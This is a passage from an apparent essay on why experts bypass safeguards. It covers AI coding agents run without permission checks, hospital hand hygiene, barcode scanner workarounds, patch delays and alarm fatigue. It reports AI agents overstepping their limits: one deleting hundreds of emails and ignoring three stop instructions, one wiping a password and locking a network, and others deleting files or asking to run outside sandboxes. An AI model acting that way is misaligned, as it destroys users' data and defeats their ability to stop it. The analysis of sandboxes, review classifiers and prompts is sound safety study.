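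Steve Yegge, another prominent programmer, has taken risks he warns against. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Yegge calls running agents with permission checks disabled "dangerous and stupid". He also says he likes giving his agents more and more freedom to see how productive they can get. He gave one access to live cloud systems, and it wiped a database password and locked his network. Yegge seems to have had some fun with the experiment, which makes it partly an optimising violation in Reason's sense. He had at least decided he was willing to bear the loss.

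#### Summer Yue

Summer Yue's case became famous because of her job as Meta's director of alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Yue was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to sort her email. According to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduces, she told it to suggest messages to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to".

The arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger and filled the agent's context window, the limited amount of text a language model can work with at once. The software then condensed the earlier conversation to make room, a process called compaction. Yue believes the condensed version left out her instruction.

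The agent began deleting email in bulk. Yue messaged it to ask what was going on, and over the next three minutes she told it three times to stop. It kept going, so she had to run to the computer hosting it. By then it had deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

When someone asked whether she had been testing the agent's guardrails or had made a rookie mistake, she said it was a rookie mistake and that she had become overconfident after the weeks of success. But she had tried the agent on unimportant email first, told it to wait for permission, and deleted the instructions she could find in its files telling it to be proactive. A person who knew nothing about the risk might have taken none of these precautions.

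Her case is therefore a poor example of a violation. She relied on a weak safeguard rather than switching off one she knew she needed. An instruction in a conversation works only while it is in the model's context and the model follows it. If the agent had been able to read messages in the mailbox but not delete them, losing the instruction would have done no damage.

The trial inbox was also too small to trigger compaction, and this difference from the real task turned out to matter, so weeks of good results didn't show how the agent would behave after compaction. Yue's knowledge of alignment didn't necessarily include how this program managed its memory.

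Her account may also be incomplete. Compaction could explain why the agent started deleting without permission, but not why it carried on after she told it to stop. She said she might have missed something in the agent's files. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent attempted to delete emails, and relies on one news report, so it does little to resolve the details.

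Yue's post had close to 10 million views by early March, according to Ahmed. An accountant's post about losing the same emails would probably have had far fewer, and a safety researcher whose agent worked as intended would have had no incident to report. Cases like this become known because they are ironic, so they may make specialists look more careless than they are.

### Reasons for leaving agents unrestricted

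Some people who focus on AI safety do let coding agents run with no restrictions, and they can defend it with more than convenience.

AI developers and safety researchers might argue that today's agents aren't dangerous enough to matter. Millions of sessions have passed without a catastrophe, and the worst likely result for one careful user is a lost folder or a stolen key. That risk can be acceptable if the person has decided what they are willing to lose. But someone who judged in January that an agent could do little harm may be running a much more capable one by December with the same settings, and may never have reassessed the risk.

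Another defence is that the benefits outweigh the risks, especially for people doing important work. An agent that saves a safety researcher ten hours a week could be worth an occasional accident. But the researcher notices the saved time every week and the risk only when something goes wrong, so an informal comparison will tend to favour the agent. The capabilities that make an agent more useful also make it more dangerous. A researcher can avoid much of this trade-off by first limiting what the agent could damage, then giving it as much freedom as possible within that limit.

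The defence of skipping safeguards most specific to AI safety is that only superintelligence matters. On this view, the decisive danger will come from a sudden jump to systems far more capable than people. The permission settings on one laptop in 2026 would not affect the outcome, so a researcher should use whatever gets the work done fastest.

The premise may be right, and few people claim that running a coding agent in bypass mode will doom humanity, but smaller harms still matter. An agent can leak a colleague's data or run malicious code long before anything like superintelligence exists. People who live under the threat of nuclear war still have good reason to remove asbestos from their roofs. The argument also covers only the effect of the researcher's own settings on the final outcome. The same laptop may hold a laboratory's unpublished research or a partner's passwords, and the people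 a leak would harm haven't agreed to the risk.

### When bypass mode is the safer choice

The best argument for bypass mode is that permission prompts protect only people who read them. A sandbox works even when nobody is paying attention.

Suppose an agent's dangerous commands would together cause a loss of D if they all ran with full access to the user's accounts and files. If the user relies on permission prompts and refuses the commands responsible for a share r of that loss, the remaining loss is (1 − r) × D. A sandbox that prevents a share b of the loss by limiting what the agent can reach leaves a loss of (1 − b) × D. The sandbox without prompts is therefore safer whenever b is greater than r.

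If users refuse about 14 per cent of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's paid testers did, a sandbox that contains more than that share of the potential loss protects better than approval prompts. If users caught 90 per cent, the sandbox would have to contain 90 per cent of the loss to match them. Using both is safest, but approval prompts add little when users are inattentive. If a sandbox contains 80 per cent of the potential loss, adding prompts at the testers' refusal rate would reduce the remaining loss from 20 per cent of the total to about 17 per cent.

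The calculation assumes that the agent attempts the same things with or without a sandbox, but people may give a sandboxed agent riskier work because they feel protected.

The value of b also depends heavily on credentials, the keys and passwords that let the agent into other systems. A sandbox around Yegge's laptop wouldn't have protected the cloud systems he had given the agent access to. It wouldn't have protected Yue's emails either, because the agent's job was to deal with them. Both agents needed narrower credentials, such as a key that allowed reading but not deleting. Network access also has to be restricted, which Willison considers much harder than controlling access to files.

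Bypass mode in a sandbox is already ordinary practice for some work. The article *Claude Code dangerously-skip-permissions* reports that Anthropic's engineers used bypass mode when they had a group of agents build a C compiler, and that they advised readers to use it in a container. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82 per cent of practitioners were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment.

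But the defence applies only to people who have set up the sandbox. Wu and colleagues found that 53 per cent of developers restricted their agents' access, and that those who granted more autonomy were no more likely to use safeguards. Willison knows the argument well, yet he still mostly uses bypass mode directly on his Mac.

A separate defence is that experienced users still supervise their agents, but now let them work and interrupt when something looks wrong. This would explain why automatic approval and interruptions both rise with experience. Anthropic favours this interpretation, and argues that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic also sells the agent and benefits when people let it run for longer, though that doesn't make the interpretation wrong.

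In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57 per cent of respondents said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69 per cent said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents, and 40 per cent said they let an agent run with little active monitoring. Those two figures add up to more than 100 per cent, so some respondents must do both at different times.

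The interruptions may not have much to do with safety. When Anthropic classified users' reasons for interrupting, the most common was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17 per cent). In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65 per cent said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task, and only 34 per cent because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. The second figure may be lower partly because agents rarely propose such commands.

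Watching an agent is also weaker protection than approval prompts against fast, irreversible actions. A prompt stops the agent until the user answers, but someone watching has to notice the problem and act before the command finishes. Yue noticed quickly and sent several messages, but the agent didn't stop. Many people also like bypass mode because they don't have to watch. Willison ate breakfast while his agent worked, relying on a container to protect his computer.

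Developers who don't watch an agent work can still check afterwards what it did, if they have a record of its actions. Checking may let them undo the damage or at least change a stolen password. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 58 per cent of practitioners wanted persistent records of this kind, but only 20 per cent of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they logged or audited what their agents did.

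## The effort that safeguards cost

An expert can know exactly how dangerous it is to skip a safeguard and still skip it because using it is hard work. In the formula above, c is the burden of using a safeguard once, including time, concentration, disruption to other work and the chance that the safeguard itself will break something.

### The compliance budget

The formula treats each safeguard as if using it had no effect on the next. Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) proposed in *The Compliance Budget* that employees have limited effort for security rules and start skipping them when it runs out.

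Suppose an office worker has to replace an expired password, log in again after every coffee break and encrypt each file before sending it. The worker weighs the trouble of each rule against its benefit, and at first follows them all. But the effort adds up, and once it reaches the worker's limit, they start skipping rules, including some they would have followed earlier in the day. A pointless rule can therefore do harm even when people obey it, because it uses up effort they could have put into a useful one.

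The evidence came from interviews with 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't comply with security policies. The main factors were the drawbacks and benefits of complying that they had experienced or expected. Expected drawbacks matter because someone who thinks encrypting a file will be a nuisance may never try it.

The interviews support the idea that people weigh the drawbacks of following a rule against the benefits, but they are weaker evidence that people have a limited budget of effort for following rules. If they did have such a budget, the effort of following one rule would make them less likely to follow another. Seventeen people's explanations can't establish that this happens, how large the budget is, or how quickly it recovers.

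### Hand hygiene over a hospital shift

If effort runs out, a person should follow the same rule less often as the working day goes on. *The Impact of Time at Work and Time off From Work* (Dai, Milkman and colleagues, 2015) tested this with records of 4,157 caregivers in 35 hospitals, who had 13.7 million opportunities to clean their hands. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Taking a Break Could Mean Life or Death*, electronic badges and sensors on the soap and sanitiser dispensers recorded whether caregivers cleaned their hands when entering and leaving patients' rooms. The caregivers knew they were being monitored.

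Hospital workers studied by Dai and colleagues followed hand-cleaning rules about 43 per cent of the time in the first hour of a 12-hour shift and 35 per cent in the last. The estimated average fall was 8.7 percentage points, and it was larger when the work was more intense. Compliance recovered more after longer breaks between shifts, especially among people who had finished the previous shift with a low rate. Both the fall and the recovery were larger when people had worked more hours in the preceding week.

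Caregivers know as much about infection in their twelfth hour as in their first, and cleaning their hands takes no longer. The researchers think compliance falls because tired people concentrate on their main task and neglect secondary ones. Caregivers may also be busier in the last hour, for example because they are handing patients over to the next shift, but that wouldn't explain why compliance is higher after a longer rest.

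This fits the idea of a budget that runs down and refills, although caring for patients presumably tired people more than following rules did. But fatigue can explain only a small part of the problem, because caregivers already missed 57 of every 100 opportunities in the first hour, when they were fresh, compared with 65 in the last.

The number of times a safeguard must be repeated may explain more about why people skip it. A nurse may have up to 100 occasions for hand-washing in a 12-hour shift, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing*. At 20 seconds each, 100 washes would take about 33 minutes, which a busy nurse might be unwilling to spend even at the start of the shift.

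### Barcode scanners that don't fit the ward

Some safeguards are so badly suited to the work that people can hardly use them properly. In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008) studied hospital systems in which a nurse scans a medicine and the patient's wristband, and a computer warns of any mismatch.

At five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006, the researchers watched nurses give medicines, interviewed staff, attended meetings about the scanners and helped one hospital analyse how the process could fail. They also examined a month of computer logs from four of the hospitals. They found 15 types of workaround and 31 probable causes.

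In one workaround, staff made extra copies of patients' wristband barcodes and stuck them on doorjambs or clipboards, or wore them on belt rings. They could then scan a patient's code without going to the bedside, but the scan no longer showed that the right patient was getting the medicine.

Other workarounds were closer to what Reason calls necessary violations. Some computer carts were too big for patients' rooms or had to stay in the corridor, plugged in. Nurses could carry in just the scanner, but then they couldn't see the cart's warning if they had the wrong patient. Taking an uncovered scanner into an isolation room would contaminate it, but a plastic bag around it could interfere with scanning. On some medicines, labels reminding staff to scan the barcode covered the barcode itself, so nobody could scan it.

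In the logs, staff overrode the system for 10.3 per cent of the medicines they recorded giving. They had to state a reason each time, and the researchers could classify 31,772 of these overrides. In more than three-quarters of them, staff reported that the barcode wouldn't scan, without explaining further. They said scanning was slower or more difficult than another method in only 35.

Convenience may have mattered more than the override log indicates. A nurse in a hurry has good reason to blame the scanner, and the computer can't detect whether they tried it more than once. Scanning a copied wristband doesn't appear in the log as an override, because the computer records it as a proper scan. Koppel and colleagues accept that overrides don't measure how common workarounds are.

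*Factors associated with workarounds in barcode-assisted medication administration in hospitals*, a Dutch study, found that the odds of a workaround were 5.61 times as high when nurses had six or more patients each as when they had five or fewer (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 10.83), after adjustment for other factors. Wards with fewer nurses may differ in other ways, but the result is what one would expect if nurses skip steps to save time.

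Scanning was often worth the trouble. Over a year at four of the American hospitals, staff apparently changed what they were doing because of 23,828 mismatch warnings, nearly four for every 1,000 scans. Many of those mismatches might have been harmless, but the scanners caught real mistakes far more often than once in 10,000 uses.

### Why administrators delay patches

System administrators, who look after an organisation's computers, know that attackers exploit unpatched software. *Security, Availability, and Multiple Information Sources* (Tiefenau, Häring and colleagues, 2020) reports a 2018 survey in which 66 of 67 administrators agreed that it was important to install security updates promptly. Many still took weeks to install them.

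*Keepers of the Machines* (Li, Rogers and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 102 American system administrators in 2017 and interviewed 17. It divided patching into five stages, starting with learning that a patch exists. The typical administrator followed five kinds of source, such as security advisories, mailing lists and online forums. Five interviewees complained of having to sort through notices that didn't concern their machines. An administrator who misses a relevant notice among them leaves a machine unpatched by mistake rather than by choice.

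Next, administrators decide whether to install the patch. Among the 102 administrators, 97 regularly installed security updates, but only 63 regularly installed other kinds. Software companies often put both in one package, so an administrator who wants a security fix may have to accept new features that could cause trouble.

Testing is the first stage at which well-informed people often delay updates on purpose. Nearly all the administrators had dealt with faulty updates, and 42 encountered one at least every few update cycles. Eighty-three said they tested updates before installing them everywhere. The most common method was to install a patch on a few machines and watch for problems before patching the rest. One administrator let patches "bake for 1+ months" on unimportant machines. Production machines, which run an organisation's live services, often came last, even though many are directly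 exposed to attackers.

Deployment adds delay, because installing a patch may require restarting a machine that people are using. Twelve of the 17 interviewees installed updates outside working hours, and some administrators needed a manager's approval first. Automation reduces the work, but one interviewee needed three months to get it working properly.

The last stage is repairing whatever the patch breaks. Forty-eight administrators said they uninstalled troublesome updates, and 35 restored an earlier copy of the system. Both methods can bring back the security flaw that the patch fixed. Fifteen tried to keep the patch and work around the problem. One interviewee had given up on patching the most important machines, saying, "Production machines, they don't get updates."

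Waiting to install a patch can be sensible because other people may find its faults first. *To Patch, or not To Patch?* (2023) describes two Microsoft patches that had no known problems at release. Users then reported faults, and Microsoft issued several more fixes and changed its official guidance. An administrator who had waited would have known more about the patches than one who installed them on the first day.

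Whether to wait a week depends on how much safer the patch becomes and how dangerous the unpatched flaw is. Waiting pays if

(q₀ − q₁) × B > p × L

where

- q₀ is the chance that the patch breaks something if installed today,
- q₁ is the chance if installed next week,
- B is the cost of the breakage,
- p is the chance that an attacker exploits the flaw during the week,
- L is the loss from an attack.

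Suppose waiting a week to install a patch cuts the risk that it breaks something from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, and a breakage takes 100 hours to fix. Waiting then saves an average of one hour. If an attack would take 500 hours to recover from and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening that week, waiting adds an average of half an hour of recovery work, so it is worthwhile. If attackers are already using the flaw and the chance is 1 in 100, waiting adds an average of five hours, and the administrator should patch at once.

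Administrators rarely know these numbers, and they may give too much weight to breakages, which they see often. They may also expect more blame for an outage they caused than for an attack.

Tiefenau and colleagues asked administrators how long it took to get an update onto all systems. Thirty answers were a week or less and 28 were longer, including nine of more than a month. These counts add up to slightly more than the number of respondents, so exact percentages would be misleading. For comparison, research cited by Li and colleagues found that ordinary users took nearly 45 days to patch half of the vulnerable programs on their desktop computers. But the administrators reported their own times, and figures from 2018 are a poor guide to how fast they patch now.

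One administrator interviewed by Tiefenau and colleagues had switched from a system that needed long interruptions for updates to one that needed almost none and made updates easy to undo. The administrator went from updating three times a year to once a week. This is a single case, but it suggests that making patches less disruptive can change the behaviour of someone who already understands why patching matters.

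Testing patches is a lot of work, but many administrators are willing to do it to prevent an outage, even when it leaves their machines open to attack for longer. So their delays aren't simply a matter of avoiding effort.

### A hundred permission prompts an hour

Each permission prompt takes little effort to review, but there can be a great many of them. If a coding agent asks for approval 100 times an hour and its user spends 10 seconds reading each request, the reading takes almost 17 minutes of each hour.

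The requests also arrive every 36 seconds on average. The user has 43 minutes left for other work, but in pieces of about 26 seconds, which are too short for most tasks. Switching to bypass mode takes one settings change and frees the whole hour.

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) examined 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, collected from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. In 158 of them, an agent had done confirmed harm, such as deleting a user's home directory. Another 49 demonstrated a possible attack, and 83 described a weakness without showing that it had caused harm.

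The way users reviewed the agent's actions contributed to 105 of the 290 cases. Eighty of these involved automatic approval, 31 involved prompts that gave the user too little information, and some involved both. According to Zhong and colleagues, people who choose bypass mode accept the risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

That explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't count how many users gave it as their reason. Their collection also leaves out the many sessions where nothing went wrong, so it can't show how common bypass mode is or how much it raises the risk.

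Some reports describe people turning off safeguards that got in their way. One person using Cursor, a programming tool with a built-in agent, switched off its protection against deleting files so that the agent could remove duplicates. The agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project. Sandboxes can also block legitimate work, such as running a project's tests. Some agents then ask to rerun the command outside the sandbox, and Zhong and colleagues found that repeated requests push users to disable the sandbox entirely.

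Even a patient user may learn little from reading a prompt. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in that file. Such a prompt has a low e in the formula, because reading it prevents little of the harm. A user who stops reading prompts like this may be right that reading them does little good, but that doesn't make it safe to approve them.

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user has reviewed them and asks for permission mainly when the agent reaches outside the project. They tested it with Claude Code on 112 simple file tasks. The average number of responses required from the user fell from 0.9 to 0.4 per task, and the agent succeeded about as often as before. Because a program answered the prompts, the tests don't show whether people would read the remaining prompts more carefully.

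### Time, interruption and irritation

Many of the steps that experts skip take only seconds, but the time adds up, so it is a better excuse for skipping them as a group than for skipping any one. A developer who turns on bypass mode avoids 17 minutes of reading an hour, 10 seconds at a time. Time can't be the whole burden, though, because people also skip quick steps they rarely have to repeat, and administrators spend weeks on careful testing.

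The interruption from permission prompts may matter more than the time they take, since a user who has to answer one every 36 seconds can't do much else. Dai suggested that the decline in hand hygiene might also appear in other secondary tasks that require a constant "switching of gears", but the hospital data can't separate the effect of switching tasks from that of tiredness.

Irritation is harder to measure. Some nurses in Koppel and colleagues' study knew how to use the scanners but disliked them because they were slow or cumbersome. A developer may also resent a prompt about a harmless command more than a useful one that takes just as long to read. Irritation is easy to confuse with habituation, in which people stop noticing a repeated signal, whether or not it annoys them.

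None of these studies varied time, interruption and irritation separately. An experiment could give two groups of developers the same 100 requests, one group as they arose and the other in a single batch, with the agent's changes held back until then. If developers skip requests mainly because reading them takes time, both groups should skip about the same number. If they skip them mainly because of the interruptions, the second group should skip fewer. A third group could get requests as long and as frequent as the first group's, but with the obviously pointless ones replaced by requests that need a decision. If the third group read more carefully than the first, irritation at pointless requests would be a likely reason.

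How to redesign the prompts would depend on whether people mind the time they take or the interruption. Shorter text would save time but do little for someone who minds being interrupted. Removing requests that nobody needs to answer should help in either case.

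## Alarms and prompts that are usually false

Experts ignore many alarms and permission prompts because nearly all turn out not to matter. When the danger is rare, even very good equipment tends to produce mostly false alarms.

### Why a good alarm is usually wrong

An alarm's positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of its soundings that point to a real problem. It depends on how common the problem is as well as on how accurate the alarm is:

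PPV = (h × r) / (h × r + f × (1 − r))

where

- r is the chance that the problem is present at a given moment,
- h is the chance that the alarm sounds if the problem is present,
- f is the chance that the alarm sounds if the problem is absent.

A sensitive alarm has a high h. But if r is one in a million, the alarm has about a million chances to go off falsely for every chance to go off correctly, so most of its alarms will be false unless f is also tiny.

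For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm on 77 intensive care beds at a San Francisco hospital for 31 days. Four nurse-researchers then judged whether 12,671 heart rhythm alarms were true, mainly by examining seven electrical traces of the heart. Pairs of the researchers agreed 95 per cent of the time in a check of 300 of these alarms.

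One of these alarms is for asystole, in which the heart stops beating. It sounds when the monitor detects no heartbeat for about five or six seconds. The researchers classed 260 asystole alarms as true and 531 as false, so the PPV was 33 per cent (260/791).

Yet a false alarm was extremely unlikely at any given moment. The patients spent 48,173 hours on the monitors, or about 17.3 million ten-second periods. If each alarm counts as one period, a true asystole alarm occurred in about 1 period in 67,000 (h × r = 0.000015) and a false one in about 1 in 33,000 (f = 0.000031). The formula gives 0.000015 / (0.000015 + 0.000031), or about 33 per cent again. Two out of three asystole alarms were false even though the monitors stayed silent in 99.997 per cent of the periods when they should have.

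Halving the number of false alarms would raise the PPV only to about 50 per cent. Designers could cut false alarms further by making the monitor wait longer before sounding, but then help would arrive later when a heart really had stopped. A nurse can check a false asystole alarm with a quick look, whereas a late alarm can lead to a death, so it is reasonable to accept several false alarms for each true one. But nurses have to listen to all the alarms, even if designers make this choice sensibly for each one.

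Asystole was one of the more reliable alarms. Across the six kinds the researchers checked, 88.8 per cent were false. One patient, whose heart produced a weak signal in most of the traces, accounted for 45 per cent of the alarms. But even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80 per cent of the other patients' alarms were false too.

True alarms can be useless too. One patient had a persistent irregular heartbeat and a heart rate of 130 to 135, just above the alarm limit of 130. Nobody adjusted the settings, and the monitor produced an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. Drew and colleagues also examined true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm. They excluded a patient whose implanted device corrected each episode, which left 168 alarms. Only 12 of these were for episodes that lasted at least 30 seconds, and guidelines don't call for drug treatment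 of shorter ones. All 12 were life-threatening, and five of the six patients who had them died.

Each bed produced 187 audible alarms a day, even though the hospital had already set its less important alarms to appear as silent messages. A nurse with two such beds would hear about 187 alarms in a 12-hour shift, or one every four minutes.

### Probability matching and habituation

People who hear many false alarms may start responding to about the same share of alarms as are real, a pattern psychologists call probability matching. *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (Bonafide et al., 2015) cites laboratory experiments in which people quickly learned to ignore unreliable alarms or answer them more slowly.

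Probability matching is a poor strategy if the alarms all look alike. If a third of them are real and a nurse answers a third at random, the nurse will reach only a third of the real emergencies. For an alarm, the PPV takes the place of p in the cost formula, so answering is worthwhile if c < PPV × e × s × L. These values are the same for alarms that look alike, so the nurse should answer all of them or none. With a PPV of 33 per cent and a life at stake, the nurse should answer every asystole alarm. Answering only some alarms makes sense when the nurse can tell which are more likely to matter, for example from the type of alarm or the patient's condition.

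Habituation, unlike probability matching, doesn't require a decision. Drew and colleagues describe a patient who died at a prestigious American hospital after several alarms for a low heart rate. None of the staff on the unit that day recalled hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

When an alarm becomes more reliable, people who are matching probabilities should answer it more often once they learn of the change. But those who have habituated may not notice the improvement, at least until the alarm sounds different or comes less often.

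### How quickly nurses respond

Bonafide and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. They counted an alarm as actionable if it led to treatment or a consultation, or should have. Only 12.9 per cent of alarms about patients' conditions were actionable in intensive care, and 1.0 per cent on a general ward.

The researchers then timed how long nurses took to check on a patient after a potentially critical alarm sounded with no clinician in the room. The table shows the nurses' modelled response times, in minutes, by the number of non-actionable alarms the same patient had produced in the previous two hours.

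| Non-actionable alarms in previous two hours | Intensive care | General ward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0–29 | 2.8 | 7.7 |
| 30–79 | 5.3 | 11.5 |
| 80 or more | 8.5 | 15.6 |

On the ward, the increase came from the slowest responses. After 80 or more non-actionable alarms, nurses answered half of the next alarms within 8.3 minutes, slightly faster than the 9.8 minutes for patients with few alarms. But they took 57.6 minutes to answer three-quarters of them, compared with 17.8 minutes. The nurses seem to have answered many alarms at their usual speed but left others much longer.

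Alarm fatigue would explain these delays, but so could differences in nurses' workload or in how ill the patients were, which the study was too small to adjust for. A nurse who had checked a restless baby five times in an hour may also have had good reason to think the sixth alarm was harmless. The nurses knew they were being filmed, and four said they had responded faster because of it.

Paine, Goel and colleagues, in *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions*, found only one other study that compared nurses' response times with the number of alarms. In that study, nurses on an adult ward took 57.6 seconds to respond to the quarter of patients with the most alarms and 45.4 seconds for the quarter with the fewest. The number of false alarms made no detectable difference to response times. This suggests that workload or repetition slowed the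 nurses, rather than their tracking of how often the alarms were right.

More recent evidence suggests that when alarms are frequent, staff slow down much less for those they consider serious. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish hospitals. Staff confirmed high-severity alarms after a median of 11 seconds and low-severity ones after 132 seconds. It took 128 extra alarms an hour to delay confirmation of a high-severity alarm by one second, but fewer than five to do the same for a low-severity one. Confirming an alarm may mean only silencing it, so these times don't show how soon anyone examined the patient.

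Waiting to respond to an alarm also tends to be rewarded. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) reports that 87 per cent of 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit lasted 30 seconds or less. A nurse who finished another task before responding would usually find that the alarm had stopped by itself.

### A dangerous command among the prompts

Permission prompts are less informative than any of these alarms. In a coding agent's manual mode, a prompt appears before most commands, whether or not they are dangerous. So h and f are both close to 1, and the PPV is just r, the share of commands that are dangerous. If that share is 1 in 1,000, a user who reads every prompt will read 999 harmless ones for each one that matters.

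Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found that 15 of the 21 agent systems they examined in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* prompt users for approval as the agent works.

Anthropic tested how well people notice a dangerous permission prompt, using 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

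The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. The classifier that reviews actions in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. It blocked 800 that the testers approved and allowed six that they refused.

The classifier missed 116 of the commands, and testers caught about 5 per cent of those, which left 110 that neither caught. Testers did even worse on these 116 commands than on the full set. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share caught only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

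Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Habituation would produce a fall like this, but it can't be the main reason testers missed the commands, because they approved about 83 per cent even near the start. Some may have already had the habit of approving prompts from earlier work, or may never have meant to read them. The people who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. That explanation would have been easier to rule out if the experimenters had chosen the moment of the swap at random, but Anthropic doesn't report whether they did.

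The 13.6 per cent figure may not apply to developers working on their own projects. The testers had nothing of their own at stake, and if they assumed the test environment was disposable, approving a destructive command was reasonable. They also weren't specialists in AI risk. Anthropic's article calls them professional testers, while the chart caption that Willison describes calls them paid developers, so it isn't clear how well they could read a shell command. Anthropic also had an interest in auto mode doing well.

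In one respect the task should have been easier than real supervision, because the planted commands were clearly dangerous.

People also approved actions they were supposed to stop in a smaller experiment by Yan, described by Salerno and colleagues. The 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some approved each action, some relied on an AI reviewer, and some wrote rules in advance about which consequences to allow. The rules blocked less overreach than either alternative, and a person had explicitly approved most of the actions in which the agent overreached.

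### When a check doesn't repay its time

The ten-second check in the earlier example saved about 13 seconds on average, so it was only just worth making, even though it prevented 90 per cent of the harm (e = 0.9 in the cost formula).

If the user pays as little attention as Anthropic's testers, e is 0.136, and the same check saves only about 2 seconds (1/10,000 × 0.136 × 144,000). After 50 prompts, e has fallen to 0.05 and the check saves 0.7 seconds. A user who spends ten seconds on each prompt and takes in almost nothing would be better off without the prompts, even if they bore the whole loss.

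Someone who isn't paying attention rarely spends ten seconds on a check. A one-second glance would still save more time than it takes at an e of 0.136, but not at 0.05, and neither result accounts for the effect of the interruption. When the potential loss is large enough, even a bad check is far better than none. If the mishap wasted 4,000 hours instead of 40, a check with an e of 0.136 would save 196 seconds on average.

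The calculation treats the share of commands caught as the share of harm prevented, which is only right if the commands people catch are about as harmful as the ones they miss. It also uses an average over 1,053 people. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the result would be the same whether everyone had roughly a one in seven chance of noticing it or one tester in seven read every prompt carefully and the rest read nothing. In the second case, prompts would be well worth the time they take, but only for the careful minority.

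A low PPV can therefore make a check worthless even if it would work well for an attentive user. After a long run of harmless prompts, the user pays less attention, so e falls and the user has less reason to keep checking.

### Overrides that are correct

Ignoring an alarm or overriding a warning can be the right decision, so how often experts do it doesn't measure their neglect. The best evidence on this comes from the alerts doctors see when they prescribe drugs by computer. The software may warn of an allergy, an excessive dose or an interaction between two drugs, and the doctor can usually override the warning.

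Doctors override most drug safety alerts. Van der Sijs began studying the subject after doctors at a Dutch hospital admitted that they often dismissed alerts without reading them. Her thesis, *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2009), includes her 2006 review of 17 papers, which found that doctors overrode 49 to 96 per cent of alerts. At one hospital, the rate rose from about 50 to 75 per cent in five years. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found almost the same range, 46.2 to 96.2 per cent. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (2022) counted 4.4 million alerts at two Saudi hospitals, where staff overrode 95 per cent. The software generated more than three alerts for every drug ordered for inpatients.

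Many of those alerts were reasonable to override. Two studies in van der Sijs's review checked whether the alerts were valid, and found that 36.5 and 39 per cent were false. In one of these studies, expert reviewers agreed with 95.6 per cent of doctors' overrides of valid alerts. A valid alert can identify a real interaction between two drugs and still be unimportant for a patient who has taken both for years. *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care* (2009) found that the odds of a clinician accepting an interaction alert were 97 per cent lower if the patient had already received the drug.

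Doctors also pay more attention to alerts about greater dangers. At one hospital in van der Sijs's review, they overrode 93 per cent of low-level interaction alerts but only 27 per cent of the most serious overdose alerts.

In Poly and colleagues' review, the share of overrides that reviewers considered appropriate ranged from 29.4 to 100 per cent overall, from 63.4 to 100 per cent for allergy alerts, and from 0 to 95 per cent for drug interactions. The hospitals' software probably differed in which interactions it flagged, and the reviewers in what they accepted as a good reason. Differences in doctors' judgement alone are unlikely to explain such a wide range for interactions.

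One study allows a rough estimate of how much an override rate exaggerates the problem. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013) covers 24,849 interaction alerts in American primary care, from software that had already screened out many unimportant ones. Clinicians overrode about 60 per cent. The researchers examined 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode most often, and judged 68.2 per cent appropriate. If the same share applied to everyone, clinicians wrongly overrode about 19 per cent of all alerts, less than a third of the override rate. Still, some of these wrong overrides put patients at risk of heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure. Five of the studies in Poly and colleagues' review looked at whether inappropriate overrides led to more harm from drugs, and all five found that they did.

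Nurses may be similarly good at knowing which alarms to leave. MacMurchy, Stemler and colleagues (2017), in *Acceptability, Feasibility, and Cost of Using Video to Evaluate Alarm Fatigue*, describe a larger study by Bonafide's group, which filmed 38 nurses for 551 hours and recorded 11,745 alarms. Only 50 of the alarms were actionable, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Study*. Nurses took an average of seven minutes to respond to alarms in general but less than one minute for the actionable ones, according to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*

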